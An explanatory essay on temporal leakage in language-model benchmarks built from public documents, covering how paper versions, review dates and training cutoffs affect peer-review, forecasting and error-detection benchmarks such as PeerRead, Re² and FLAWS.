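# Temporal leakage in benchmarks built from public documents

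## What it means for a benchmark to leak the future

A benchmark is a set of tasks with known answers. Researchers run a language model on the tasks and measure how closely its output matches those answers. Writing tasks by hand is slow, and experts who can supply the answers are expensive, so many builders take both from public documents. An earlier document can serve as the task and a later one as the answer key. For example, a benchmark might pair a scientific paper with other scientists' criticism of it, a question about the next year with a record of the outcome, or a bug report with the programmer's fix.

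A model is usually tested after both the earlier document and the later one containing the answers have been published, sometimes years after. The builder therefore chooses a past date, called the as-of date, and the model is supposed to know only what was available by then. Temporal leakage occurs when information from after that date reaches the model and helps its score. The score then mixes what the model worked out with what it had already read. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) applies this idea to individual claims in a model's written reasoning. A claim leaks if its date is later than the reference date, and a separate weight records how far it moved the prediction. Separating the two makes sense because a model can mention a later fact that has no bearing on the answer.

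### A paper, a question and a bug

Before a journal accepts a paper, its editors send the manuscript to a few specialists, whose reviews list the faults they find. The authors answer in a written reply, the rebuttal, and usually revise the manuscript. The final text for publication is called the camera-ready version, and by then the manuscript that the reviewers read may no longer be available. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) wanted AI models to review the same text as the human reviewers of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals, so they kept only papers that also existed as preprints from before the review. A preprint is a manuscript that its authors upload to a public server before any journal has accepted it (ASAPbio, *What is a preprint?*). Authors can post newer versions later, and most servers keep the old ones. In this design,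 the preprint is the source version, the particular dated version of a document that the model receives. The reviews are the evaluated material, the later text or outcome with which the benchmark's builder compares the model's answer.

Forecasting questions have less text and a cleaner answer. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of whether anyone would detonate a nuclear weapon in 2023. The source is the question, perhaps with some news articles from before the as-of date, and the evaluated material is the outcome, which became final on 1 January 2024. The model answers with a probability and is graded by the Brier score, the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and a forecaster who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25. Suppose an event did happen, and a model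 using only evidence from before the as-of date would have given it a 40% chance, for a Brier score of 0.36. If a vague memory of later headlines raises the forecast to 70%, the score improves to 0.09, even though the model did not fully recall the outcome.

The code example comes from *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which builds its tasks from GitHub, a site where programmers keep and discuss code. In each task, a user has opened an issue describing a bug, and the project has adopted a programmer's fix. The model receives the text of the issue and the code as it was before the fix, and has to write its own fix. The benchmark then runs the project's tests, at least one of which failed before the human fix and passed after it. A model can therefore succeed by finding a different solution or by reproducing the human one from memory.

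### Three ways in

Later information can be in the document the model receives, in material it looks up while working, or in its weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training.

A benchmark can leak the future through a source document when the version used already reflects the material the model is tested on. Suppose the builder of a review benchmark cannot find the submitted manuscript and uses the camera-ready version instead. If the reviewers asked for a missing control experiment and the authors ran it, the text now includes it. In *From peer review nuances to best practices*, Lu (2026) warns against training a reviewing model on camera-ready papers paired with their reviews, because the camera-ready version has probably addressed some of the reviewers' complaints. In a test, using this version can lower the model's score, because the model cannot point out a fault that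 has been fixed. It can also raise the score if the text contains traces of the reviews, such as a new paragraph defending an assumption that a reviewer attacked. Only the second effect is leakage in the strict sense, but both distort the comparison.

To prevent this kind of leak, the source version must at least predate the evaluated material. But a rough draft from two years earlier would meet that requirement and still make a poor test, so careful builders do version matching, which means looking for the version that existed when the reviewers or the programmer started work.

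The leak through retrieval occurs during the test itself. Many tests let the model search the web or open files, where it may find the published reviews, a report of the outcome or the repaired code. The retrieval condition is that nothing the model can reach during the test may postdate the as-of date, and this covers more than search results. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that the comments, advertisements and sidebars around an old article can reflect the present day, and that the standing instructions a developer places before every conversation sometimes mention recent events. A test with a single clean document and no search tool easily meets the retrieval condition.

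Leakage through training happens before the test begins. Developers train models on web text in bulk, so a model may have learned any answer that was online when the text was collected. To prevent this, the training cutoff must come before the availability date of the evaluated material. The training cutoff is the date after which, by the developer's account, the training data contain nothing, and the availability date is the day on which the public could first read the material. Jimenez and colleagues therefore stress that builders can keep adding newer issues to their benchmark, because if an issue is newer than the model's training data, its solution is too. Karger and colleagues go further and ask only questions that nobody can answer yet.

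A model can learn the answer to a benchmark question even if the benchmark is not in its training data. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) traces this leak to a common cause in backtests, which test forecasts on events that are already decided. Events after the as-of date both settle the answer and give rise to the articles on which the developer then trains the model. One of the paper's examples is whether a certain country will enter a recession by the end of 2023. A model trained on articles about the recession can answer correctly without having been trained on the question.

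For the same reason, information can leak even when the outcome becomes final after the model's training cutoff, as the training condition requires. If the nuclear question is set on 1 January 2023, a model whose training data stop at the end of November meets the condition. But it may know that eleven months have passed without a detonation, which no forecaster knew on 1 January. Where practical, it is safer to require a training cutoff before the as-of date.

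### One preprint and two models

A hypothetical case shows how one condition can hold without another. Authors post a preprint on 10 January, and three reviewers write their reviews in March. The journal publishes the paper and the reviews together on 12 November. The following spring, a builder makes a benchmark item from the preprint and the reviews, with 1 March of the publication year as the as-of date. The builder gives the preprint to two models without search tools. Their training cutoffs are 31 August and 31 December of the publication year.

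| Condition | Dates to compare | August model | December model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | preprint 10 January, reviews March | met | met |
| Retrieval | only file supplied 10 January, as-of date 1 March | met | met |
| Training | cutoff, reviews public 12 November | met | not met |

The builder has matched the versions perfectly, but this protects only the test of the August model. The document condition compares two documents, while the training condition compares one of them with a model, so matching the documents carefully cannot change what the developer trained the model on. A benchmark can therefore be free of leakage only for a given model, and newer models will eventually have training cutoffs later than its dates.

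Kim and colleagues meet the document condition by using preprints. But the papers came out between January 2020 and October 2025, and the models tested were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. If the reviews of the older papers came out at about the same time as the papers themselves, the training condition cannot hold for those papers.

Because the December model fails the condition, it could have learned the reviews, but it did not necessarily do so. Its developer may have left out the journal's website, or the model may have retained nothing from that page. The August model is also somewhat less safe than the table suggests. Suppose the authors posted a second version of the preprint in June, revised in response to reviews they had received privately. That version would have indirectly made public some of what the reviewers thought, and the August model could have learned it.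 The availability date should therefore be the date of the first public text that reveals the answer.

Both models may have been trained on the January preprint, which had been online for more than seven months by the earlier of the two cutoffs.

### Having seen the source, having seen the answer

Whether a model's exposure to a preprint matters depends on what the preprint contains. Contamination, broadly defined, is the presence of a benchmark's sources or answers in a model's training data, which covers two situations that differ greatly in importance. *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (Sainz, Campos and colleagues, 2023) separates raw text contamination, where the model has seen the original text, from annotation contamination, where it has seen the correct labels. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) makes much the same distinction between inputs alone and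 inputs with their labels. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) defines contamination more narrowly, counting only information that gives a signal for the correct label of at least one test item. By that standard, a model that was trained on the preprint but on nothing about its reviews is not contaminated.

Having seen a source document may be harmless if the document does not contain the answer, but some sources contain part of the answer. A specialist who read a preprint in February could still review it fairly in March, because the preprint does not contain the verdict. Sainz and colleagues, however, mention a name-recognition dataset built from the links in Wikipedia articles. A model that has read those articles with their markup has an advantage in telling where each name begins and ends. A much-discussed preprint raises a similar worry, since the people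 who discuss it online tend to say what is wrong with it.

If the December model has read the reviews, however, it gets the same score for repeating their criticisms from memory as for reaching them by its own judgement. The model may still be an excellent reviewer, but the score is no longer evidence of that. Sainz and colleagues call an experiment completely invalidated when the model has seen the labels of the test items.

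Zhang and Stadie distinguish answer leakage, where the model has memorised the outcome, from evidence leakage, where it has learned later information that correlates with the outcome. The eleven quiet months of 2023 and the revised preprint of June are both evidence of this second kind. Evidence leakage is easy to confuse with the recency effect, a model's legitimately better knowledge of matters close to its training cutoff.

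### Which date

All the conditions compare dates, and a public document has several, including when it was written, published and last edited, and it may also have a date when a web archive saved a copy. The invented reviews were written in March and published in November. The document condition depends on the March date, because that is when the reviewers had the manuscript. The training condition depends on the November date, because a developer cannot collect the reviews before they are published.

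For retrieval, the date of a page's last edit matters most, and it is often not shown. Paleka and colleagues note that web pages change while the publication date at the top stays the same, so an article dated January can contain a sentence written in June.

An archive timestamp, the date on which a web archive saved a page, shows only that the page existed by then. Dodge and colleagues used a page's earliest date in the Internet Archive as a stand-in for its date of writing, which they describe as often impossible to obtain, and warned that the archive sometimes reaches a page many months after its creation. The timestamp is good evidence for a source version, because the saved text cannot be newer than the copy, but it can be badly misleading for the evaluated material. If reviews went online in July and the archive first saved them in November, a model with an August cutoff would wrongly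 seem to meet the training condition.

The training cutoff is just as uncertain. Anthropic's 2025 *Models overview* page for developers gave two dates for each model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a training data cutoff of July 2025, but its knowledge was "most extensive and reliable" only through January. The July date is the relevant one for leakage, because even patchy knowledge of the spring can leak. The two dates can also coincide, as on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page, which gives June 2026 for both. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page has a single "knowledge cutoff", 30 April 2026. As Paleka and colleagues point out, such dates exist to tell users when a model's answers may be out of date. They may describe only pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and later stages can add newer material. For some resources, a model's knowledge may also best match an old version, which puts its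 effective cutoff for them well before the official date.

A model's release date is the one date that its developer cannot easily get wrong. Since the weights of a released version normally stay fixed, Paleka and colleagues treat this date as a strict upper limit on what the model can have learned in training. Claude Fable 5.1 was released on 1 September 2026, at least two months after its stated cutoff. A cautious builder can therefore choose a time window (the range of dates within which a document must fall to enter the dataset) that opens only after the release, though the dataset will be smaller and the builder will have to wait longer for it.

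## Peer review datasets and the version of the paper that reviewers read

Choosing the right date helps little if nobody kept the document as it was on that date, and datasets of peer reviews have had this problem from the start. Kang, Ammar and colleagues (2018), in *A Dataset of Peer Reviews (PeerRead)*, released the first public dataset of reviews of research papers, with 14,784 papers and 10,770 reviews from conferences on machine learning and language processing. They used it to predict from a paper whether a conference would accept it and what scores reviewers would give it for qualities such as clarity and originality. A fair prediction has to use the paper as it was before the decision. Whether PeerRead includes that version varies across the dataset's five parts, because they came from different sources.

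| Part of PeerRead | Papers | Reviews | Version of the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIPS 2013–2017 | 2,420 | 9,152 | not stated, accepted papers only |
| ICLR 2017 | 427 | 1,304 | "submissions", no version stated |
| ACL 2017 | 137 | 275 | drafts, with the authors' consent |
| CoNLL 2016 | 22 | 39 | drafts, with the authors' consent |
| arXiv 2007–2017 | 11,778 | none | first version on arXiv |

### PeerRead's two date rules

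The largest part of the dataset comes from arXiv, where most computer scientists post their preprints. This part has no reviews, only labels for whether a conference accepted each paper. Kang and colleagues kept the first arXiv version of every paper, "for consistency". This excludes changes made in later uploads and treats accepted and rejected papers alike. Otherwise, many accepted papers would appear in their polished final form, and a program could learn to predict acceptance from the polish.

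The first arXiv version of a paper may not be the one that reviewers read. Some authors upload nothing until a conference has accepted the paper, so the first version is the camera-ready one, which already includes the changes reviewers requested. Others upload a rough draft a year before they submit, and the reviewers read something quite different.

The other date rule helps infer which papers a conference rejected, since arXiv does not record this. Kang and colleagues labelled a preprint "probably rejected" if it met four conditions: none of nine target venues had accepted it; its authors had filed it under one of three computer science categories and none outside the field; they had first uploaded it within a month of a venue's submission deadline, before or after; and at least one accepted paper had the same upload date. They gave 8,887 papers this label.

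A paper dated within the window was plausibly written for one of these venues, but the date does not establish that it was submitted. The window also extends a month past the deadline, so a paper in the dataset may contain changes made after submission. Reviews seldom come back within a month, so those changes probably don't respond to reviews from that conference. With nine venues, however, a date three weeks after one deadline may fall just after another venue has sent out its rejections, and the text may already respond to the reviews that led to its rejection there.

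Kang and colleagues describe such an upload window only for the rejected papers. They found the accepted papers by matching titles and authors against a bibliography, so a camera-ready text first uploaded long after the deadline could be among them. A program might then get part of its accuracy from distinguishing finished papers from unfinished ones. On the language-processing papers, the best program reached 75.7% accuracy, compared with 68.9% for always guessing the more common label, but it is impossible to say how much of that difference comes from recognizing finished papers.

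Kang and colleagues checked the labels. They found 364 preprints whose authors had noted an acceptance at one of the target venues, and their method had labelled 352 of them as accepted. Only one of the other twelve was a real mistake, caused by a changed title. This is good evidence that the method labelled few accepted papers as rejected, but it doesn't establish the date of the text.

### Which version the NIPS part holds

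Later descriptions of PeerRead tend to treat it as a collection of drafts. Lu lists a single paper version, "initial", for ACL, ICLR and NeurIPS (formerly NIPS), and Parsa and Rezaei (2026), in *More Than Mimicking Reviewers*, refer to the dataset's "14.7K drafts". Kang and colleagues also use the word "drafts" for the whole dataset.

"Initial" is probably the wrong description of the papers in the NIPS part. From 2013 the conference published anonymous reviews alongside all its accepted papers, and Kang and colleagues collected those papers with their reviews. They don't state which version they collected, but a paper published after acceptance is most likely the final one. "Initial" does fit the ACL and CoNLL parts, where the authors agreed to release their drafts through the reviewing system.

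The NIPS part also contains 9,152 of PeerRead's 10,770 reviews (85%). Anyone who trains or tests a reviewing model on PeerRead and assumes that the reviewers read these exact texts is therefore relying mainly on the part where that assumption is least likely to be true.

The ICLR part raises a similar but smaller doubt. Kang and colleagues removed one feature at a time from their best program for predicting acceptance. Removing the feature that recorded whether a paper had an appendix lowered accuracy the most, by 5.4 percentage points. Researchers often use appendices for the extra experiments that reviewers ask for. If some of these PDFs date from after the discussion with reviewers, the appendix may partly be a result of the review whose outcome the program was supposed to predict.

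### Selecting a version by its date

A better rule is to compare each version's date with the date of submission. Sundar, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Metag*, used such a rule to build a dataset that links reviewers' requests at ICLR 2024 to the edits authors made in response. They needed one text from before the reviews and another from after. Their procedure for the earlier text can be summarized in five steps.

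1. Find the paper on arXiv. Sundar and colleagues searched for its title in Semantic Scholar, an index of scientific papers, and dropped the paper if the best result differed from the title by more than 5%.
2. List all its arXiv versions with their upload dates.
3. Look up the date on which the authors submitted the paper to the conference.
4. Keep the latest version uploaded on or before that date.
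5. If there is no such version, or no version history, discard the paper.

Suppose a conference has its deadline on 25 September, releases reviews on 5 November and announces decisions in January. A team submits a paper on the day of the deadline and uploads three versions to arXiv, on 10 June, 22 September and 14 February. The rule selects the September version. PeerRead's rule would select the June draft, which may lack half the experiments. A builder who downloaded the current file would get the February version, in which the team has already fixed the problems the reviewers raised.

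If the authors had waited and made their first upload on 2 October, the rule would exclude the paper, although the October text is very likely the one they had submitted a week earlier. A builder could keep the paper by moving the cut-off to 4 November, the day before the reviews came out. That still prevents a leak through the document, because authors can't revise a paper in response to reviews they haven't received. However, some texts will contain small changes that the reviewers never saw.

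Even the strict rule selects a version that is close to the submitted file but may not be identical to it. In the example, the authors had three more days to edit after their September upload.

The rule can also exclude most of the papers. Parsa and Rezaei started with 10,000 submissions to ICLR 2026. They found an arXiv version from before submission for 2,123 of them, and used timestamps on the conference's website to find a file from before the reviews for 1,548. Because 273 papers were found both ways, the total was 3,398. They kept 43% of rejected papers (1,940 of 4,473) but only 26% of papers accepted as posters (1,331 of 5,127), so a benchmark built this way has a different mix of papers from the conference it came from.

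All the papers recovered through arXiv were also public before the reviewers started reading, so they are more likely to be in a model's training data.

### Files that OpenReview no longer shows

Builders need arXiv because the conferences' own records can be incomplete. ICLR, NeurIPS and many other conferences run their reviewing on OpenReview, a website that can show submissions, reviews and authors' replies to the public. Authors upload revised files to the same entry. Lu warns that for ICLR and NeurIPS in 2024 and 2025, later revisions may have overwritten the initial PDFs and scores, which are not available in the revision history.

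Only the camera-ready version of an accepted paper remains, and it differs systematically from the submission. *What Can Natural Language Processing Do for Peer Review?* (2024) explains that authors must work the reviewers' suggestions into it and keep the promises they made in their rebuttal. Rejected papers have no camera-ready version. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) reports that the public file of a rejected ICLR 2026 paper was the one reviewers had read, while only authors and organisers could open the revision histories of accepted papers. A test of whether a model can tell accepted from rejected papers would then compare revised texts with unrevised ones.

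Alharbi searched the Internet Archive for copies of accepted papers saved during the review period and found 16. To confirm that these were the versions reviewers had read, Alharbi took reviews that quote the paper by line number and checked the quotations against the recovered text. A matching quotation is stronger evidence than a date because it links the file directly to what a reviewer read, but this check works only where reviewers quote by line.

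Alharbi concluded from this search that almost no pre-review versions of accepted papers are publicly available. That seems too pessimistic, since Parsa and Rezaei recovered 1,392 accepted papers from the same conference. They allowed arXiv preprints as well as dated files from OpenReview, and did not require the text to match the reviewers' quotations. For most benchmarks, a preprint from just before the deadline is probably good enough.

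Earlier versions used to be easier to get. *CASIMIR* (2024), a collection made for studying how authors revise, has 121,492 PDFs for 29,504 articles, with reviews and at least two versions of every article. Whether benchmark builders could get earlier versions therefore depends partly on when they downloaded the papers and which conferences they covered.

*Re²* is a dataset of 19,926 papers with 70,668 reviews from 45 conferences and workshops between 2017 and 2025. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), who built it, criticise most earlier datasets for pairing reviews with papers that may have been revised since. To avoid this, they collected every venue's submission deadline and took the last version of each paper from before that deadline, using the paper's "Revision History" page on OpenReview. This is the same rule as above, applied directly on OpenReview without going through arXiv.

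But some of these papers come from the years for which Lu reports that the history lacks the initial files. The two accounts can both be true, since Lu writes only that the files "may" be gone, and Zhang and colleagues may have dropped the papers for which they found nothing suitable. The size of the dataset fits that reading. Zhang and colleagues list an older collection, ReviewMT, with 26,841 papers from ICLR alone, more than Re² has from all its venues. A user who wants the 2024 and 2025 papers would still do well to check a sample against the reviews, as Alharbi did.

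### Keeping the drafts from the start

Researchers can also collect drafts during review instead of recovering them later. *NLPEER* (Dycke, Kuznetsov and Gurevych, 2022) contains 5,672 papers and stores the submitted draft and the revised paper as separate documents. For two of its five parts, authors and reviewers at language processing conferences donated their drafts and reviews. Where final versions were missing, Dycke and colleagues added them from the ACL Anthology, the field's public archive. They also included the ACL and CoNLL parts of PeerRead. They left out the NIPS part because of consent and licensing, so the parts they kept were the ones with real drafts.

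Donation has its own drawbacks. A conference later accepted all 476 papers in the part of NLPEER from ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing system of the Association for Computational Linguistics, so researchers cannot use that part to study rejection. Another 87% of the papers in NLPEER come from F1000Research, a platform that publishes manuscripts before they are openly reviewed. F1000Research keeps every version public, which solves the version problem, but its papers range from medicine to science policy and its reviewers work differently from those at a machine learning conference.

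ACL Rolling Review now keeps the initial draft, the camera-ready version, and the scores from before and after the rebuttal. Lu presents these data as the complete alternative to the OpenReview collections. Builders who depend on other venues have to collect papers and scores before they are revised, or use another source. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) uses initial ICLR 2027 scores collected on 6 November 2026, one day after the conference released the reviews. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) relies on ICLR 2026 papers downloaded before revised files appeared and on manuscripts from the preprint server Research Square.

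Many researchers do not report which version they used. Lu checked eight studies that apply language models to peer review data and found that one specified the version of the paper and two specified the version of the scores.

### Testing on camera-ready papers and saying so

Some researchers use the camera-ready files and account for the consequences. *What Makes a Good AI Review?* (Jin, 2026) compared four public AI reviewing systems on 48 AI safety papers, half of them accepted. The systems received the camera-ready PDF of each accepted paper and, with six exceptions, the original submission of each rejected one. Jin measured how well the faults a system listed agreed with those the human reviewers listed, and how much weight the system gave them.

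Such a comparison easily goes wrong when the paper has been revised. If a system does not mention a missing experiment, it may have overlooked the gap, or the experiment may have since been added. Jin therefore took the 170 concerns that the area chairs (the senior reviewers who weigh the reviews and recommend a decision) had treated as resolved, and checked whether each fix was visible in the PDF that the systems read. For 40 of them, or 24%, it was not. A system that raises one of those 40 is right about the text it was given, but Jin counts raising any of the other 130 as an error because the PDF already addresses them.

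This record-keeping makes the results usable, though not all equally. Jin's main figures on how many of the reviewers' concerns a system finds come from the rejected papers, where the version is usually the one the reviewers read. On the accepted papers, the main finding is that the systems are too severe. Most systems marked between 25% and 55% of their own concerns as grounds for rejection, although the chairs had treated none of the reviewers' concerns that way. Reading the wrong version probably reduced this severity, because the papers had been improved and should have given the systems less to object to.

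Comparisons between systems are also more reliable than comparisons with humans, since all the systems read the same file. They can still be skewed, because a system that is good at finding the faults reviewers find can lose more of its score when the authors have already fixed them.

Camera-ready files can also reveal the decision. ICLR's final format prints a notice of publication at the top of the page. Sundar and colleagues show a sample from their dataset in which the two versions of the paper have more than a thousand differences, and the first is the added line "PUBLISHED AT ICLR 2024". A model asked whether a conference would accept the paper could answer from this header alone. The header "Under review" is almost as informative if it appears only on the rejected papers.

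Jin covered the "Under review" headers with white rectangles and cut out the "Published at" and "Accepted" headers more narrowly. An earlier attempt to treat both kinds the same way had damaged the fonts in three PDFs. Alharbi cropped the page headers and removed the author names, acknowledgements and reference lists. A builder who covers text should also check the text that a program extracts from the file, because it can still contain the covered words.

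This kind of redaction removes the statement that the paper was accepted but leaves other signs of acceptance. The final version may have an extra page, a link to released code, or a paragraph answering an objection that appears nowhere else in the text. Removing these signs would require rewriting the paper.

### How much the version matters at EMNLP 2025

ACL Rolling Review keeps both versions of papers and scores, so Lu could measure what happens when a dataset builder uses the wrong version. Lu used 2,054 submissions and 3,006 reviews from EMNLP 2025, a large conference on language processing.

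Lu first measured how much the papers had changed, using a word-level edit distance. This is the number of words inserted, deleted or replaced to turn the draft into the camera-ready text, scaled by length, so 0 means no change. The median distance was 0.31 for sections on methods and results, and 0.13 both for introductions and conclusions and for sections on motivation and related work. The means were higher, at 0.40 for methods and results and about 0.30 for the rest, because some authors rewrote far more than most.

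So the revisions are heaviest in the parts that reviewers criticise most. Papers with middling to low initial scores also had the most words added or removed. Reviewers had the most to say about these papers, and using the wrong version of them would harm a benchmark most. Some changes will have had causes other than the reviews, such as a more generous page limit.

Next, Lu had four language models review the papers and give each an overall score from 1 to 5. At first, the improved versions got almost the same average scores, as the first two columns show, although one would expect them to score higher.

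| Model | Draft | Camera-ready, with author names | Camera-ready, names removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.84 | 3.84 | 3.85 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 3.66 | 3.70 | 3.78 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3.99 | 3.97 | 4.01 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3.81 | 3.84 | 3.88 |

The comparison looked flat because two changes partly offset each other. The camera-ready papers have better text than the drafts, but they also list authors and institutions, which the drafts omit because reviewing at this venue is anonymous. Lu removed the names from the camera-ready papers and ran the models again. For gpt-oss-120b, the better text raises the average score by 0.12, from 3.66 to 3.78, and putting the names back lowers it by 0.08, for a net rise of 0.04. For Qwen3.5-27B, the text raises the score by 0.07 and the names lower it by 0.04.

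With the names removed, the larger model of each family scored the camera-ready version significantly higher than the draft, while the two smaller models showed no significant difference. The names had a significant effect on three of the four models. They made the models stricter, which is odd because earlier studies had found that famous authors or institutions could sway a model's judgement of a paper. A benchmark builder who had run only the first comparison would have concluded that the version hardly matters.

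The largest of the four rises comes from gpt-oss-120b, the model that cannot have seen the final versions of the papers in training. OpenAI released it in August 2025, and the conference took place in November.

The effect is still small, at 0.12 points on a scale with steps of 0.5. Average scores are probably not very sensitive to it, though, and a benchmark that compares individual faults would be affected more.

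The version of the human scores mattered more. Reviewers changed the overall score after the rebuttal in 29.7% of reviews. The change was half a point in 24.2% of all reviews, and about two thirds of those changes moved the score to a different recommendation level. Reviewers often leave the text of a review unchanged, so a dataset without the initial scores will pair text written before the rebuttal with scores given after it. The answer key then reflects an exchange that the text does not contain.

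To see how this affects a benchmark, Lu asked the models to predict the scores from the review texts. The table gives the share of predictions within half a point of the reviewer's score.

| Predictor | Measured against initial scores | Measured against post-rebuttal scores |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 64% | 72% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 74% | 76% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 73% | 78% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 79% | 75% |
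| Always the most common score | 71% | 70% |

Qwen3.5-27B is clearly the best model when predictions are compared with the initial scores, which reviewers gave to the same versions of the papers that the models read. When predictions are compared with the post-rebuttal scores, Qwen3.5-27B drops to third, the smaller Qwen3.5-9B ranks first, and all three models other than Qwen3.5-27B appear better than they are. The mismatch inflates the results even more under root mean squared error, which gives large errors more weight. By that measure, only Qwen3.5-27B beats always predicting the most common score when the initial scores are used, but three of the four models do when the post-rebuttal scores are used.

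Lu does not explain why the wrong key favours the weaker models. If rebuttals mostly raise scores and these models tend to guess too high, the later scores would have moved towards their guesses. A researcher choosing between the two Qwen models on an OpenReview dataset without initial scores could pick the worse one and have no way of knowing.

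## Benchmarks that use only papers newer than the model

Even a perfectly matched draft doesn't prevent leakage if the model was trained on the paper and its reviews. Benchmark builders usually guard against this by using only documents that became public after the latest training cutoff among the models to be tested. They then don't need to know what training data the developers collected, as long as the cutoff and publication dates are right.

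### FLAWS and the papers of ICML 2025

Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) built *FLAWS* to test whether language models can find mistakes in research papers. They took papers from ICML 2025, a large machine learning conference, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5 rewrite passages so that one of a paper's main claims no longer held. The model being tested receives the altered PDF and returns up to ten suspicious excerpts. It succeeds if one matches the text affected by the error. The benchmark has 713 paper-error pairs.

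A model trained on the original paper may be able to detect the inserted errors, even though the errors did not exist before the benchmark. Suppose a paper states that its method gets slower as the data grow, and the inserted error changes this to a claim of constant speed. A model that has memorized the original can detect the changed sentence without following the argument. For most benchmarks, having seen the source is much less serious than having seen the answer, but here the answer is the difference between the source and the altered copy.

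Xi and colleagues therefore included only papers that first appeared on arXiv after January 2025, and obtained 623 on 9 October 2025. The table compares the earliest possible paper date, 1 February 2025, with the cutoffs of the five models they tested and two newer ones. The last column shows the share of errors a model found with ten excerpts.

| Model | Training cutoff | Cutoff relative to 1 February 2025 | Errors found |
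|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | July 2024 | 6 months earlier | 35.2% |
| GPT 5 | 30 September 2024 | 4 months earlier | 39.1% |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | 2 months earlier | 23.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | January 2025 | no gap | 19.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | July 2025 | 6 months later | 21.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 15 months later | not tested |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | June 2026 | 17 months later | not tested |

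Claude Sonnet 4.5 breaks the rule, as Xi and colleagues admit in a footnote. They first tried Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose November 2024 cutoff was early enough, but replaced it because it often failed to find any errors. They give Claude Sonnet 4.5's cutoff as March 2025, but in its October 2025 documentation Anthropic lists July 2025 for that model and March 2025 for the older Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1. The conference took place in July, so the model could have read some of the papers if its cutoff was March, and probably most of them if it was July.

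Xi and colleagues point out in defence that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did poorly anyway. Leakage therefore did not put it at the top, but may still have raised its score. It ranks fourth overall and Gemini 2.5 Pro fifth, with only 1.7 percentage points between them when each may return ten excerpts, and Gemini is ahead when each may return three. A little leakage could have decided which of them came last. The rest of the ranking looks more reliable because the two models with the earliest cutoffs found the most errors, which is the opposite of what leakage would produce.

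The guarantee no longer holds for newer models. All 623 papers were public before the cutoff that OpenAI states for GPT-6 Astra, and before June 2026, the date Anthropic lists for its current models. Xi and colleagues released the benchmark in November 2025, so these models' training data could also include the altered papers and the list of errors. The guarantee had already weakened by 5 February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6* page gives the end of the model's training data as August 2025, a month after the conference.

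### When a new paper is old text

A date rule also fails if the text was public before its listed date. A paper first posted as a preprint may have been available a year or more before its publication date.

FLAWS uses the date of the first arXiv version, which is much better than the publication date, but the text can have been public even earlier. ICLR, for example, makes its submissions public during review, including those it later rejects. It announced its 2025 decisions in January, about a week before the ICML deadline. A team whose paper ICLR had rejected could submit it to ICML and upload it to arXiv for the first time in February. The paper would pass the FLAWS rule, although its text had been on OpenReview since the previous autumn, before the stated cutoffs of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

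One way to catch such cases is to search for earlier versions. Gloire and Mitra (2026) did this in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, for a test in which a model reads a title and abstract and picks the author from five names. A model that had seen a preprint with the names on it could recall the answer. Gloire and Mitra collected about 25,000 papers dated January 2024 to October 2025, for two models whose training cutoffs they place in 2023. They then compared the titles and abstracts with arXiv preprints up to 31 December 2023 and removed every match.

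The matching was fuzzy, meaning that a program scores how similar two pieces of text are and accepts pairs that are close enough. This can handle a changed hyphen or a reworded phrase, but it is less good at recognising a paper that its authors have retitled, especially if they have also rewritten the abstract. It also finds only papers in the collection it searches. Gloire and Mitra note that they may have missed versions on bioRxiv (biology preprints), SSRN (mostly social science) and personal web pages. A recorded talk, a thesis chapter or a workshop paper can also reveal the same work, often under another title.

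The harm from a missed match depends on what the builder uses matching for. Sundar and colleagues searched for the preprint of each conference paper and dropped the paper if they found no close match, so a miss only made their dataset smaller. Gloire and Mitra keep papers that have no match, so every miss is a possible leak. A builder who does the same should set the similarity threshold low and accept losing some papers that merely resemble an older one.

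### One paper in 200

To check the filter, Gloire and Mitra drew 200 of the remaining papers at random and searched the web for each by title and author. For one paper (0.5%), they found an earlier public version that the filter had missed.

Finding one paper with an earlier version in a sample of 200 gives an exact 95% confidence interval of about 0.01% to 2.75% for the true rate. If the true rate were 2.75%, about one sample of 200 in forty would contain at most one such paper. Gloire and Mitra analysed more than 12,000 papers. For 12,000 papers, the interval corresponds to between 2 and 330 with an earlier version, and the best estimate is 60.

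The interval accounts only for sampling error. It assumes that the web search found every earlier version, which is unlikely because a title search, like the filter, can miss retitled papers. If the search found only half of the earlier versions, the upper limit would be about 5.5%. Gloire and Mitra also describe the versions they counted as "pre-2023", although their filter ran to the end of 2023. This may be a slip for "pre-2024", but if they meant it literally, the audit ignored versions from 2023, when a preprint of a 2024 paper is most likely to have appeared.

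Even so, the audit is useful, because a small share of leaked papers has a limited effect on accuracy. The better of the two models picked the right author for 42.3% of papers, compared with 20% for guessing. If 5.5% of the papers had leaked and the model got all of them right from memory, its accuracy on the rest would still be about 39%, so leakage of this kind cannot explain the main result.

Missed preprints could matter more for comparisons between fields. The models did better on medical papers than on computer science papers, and a search of arXiv will miss many medical preprints. The audit does not separate the fields, so it can't show whether missed preprints contributed to the difference.

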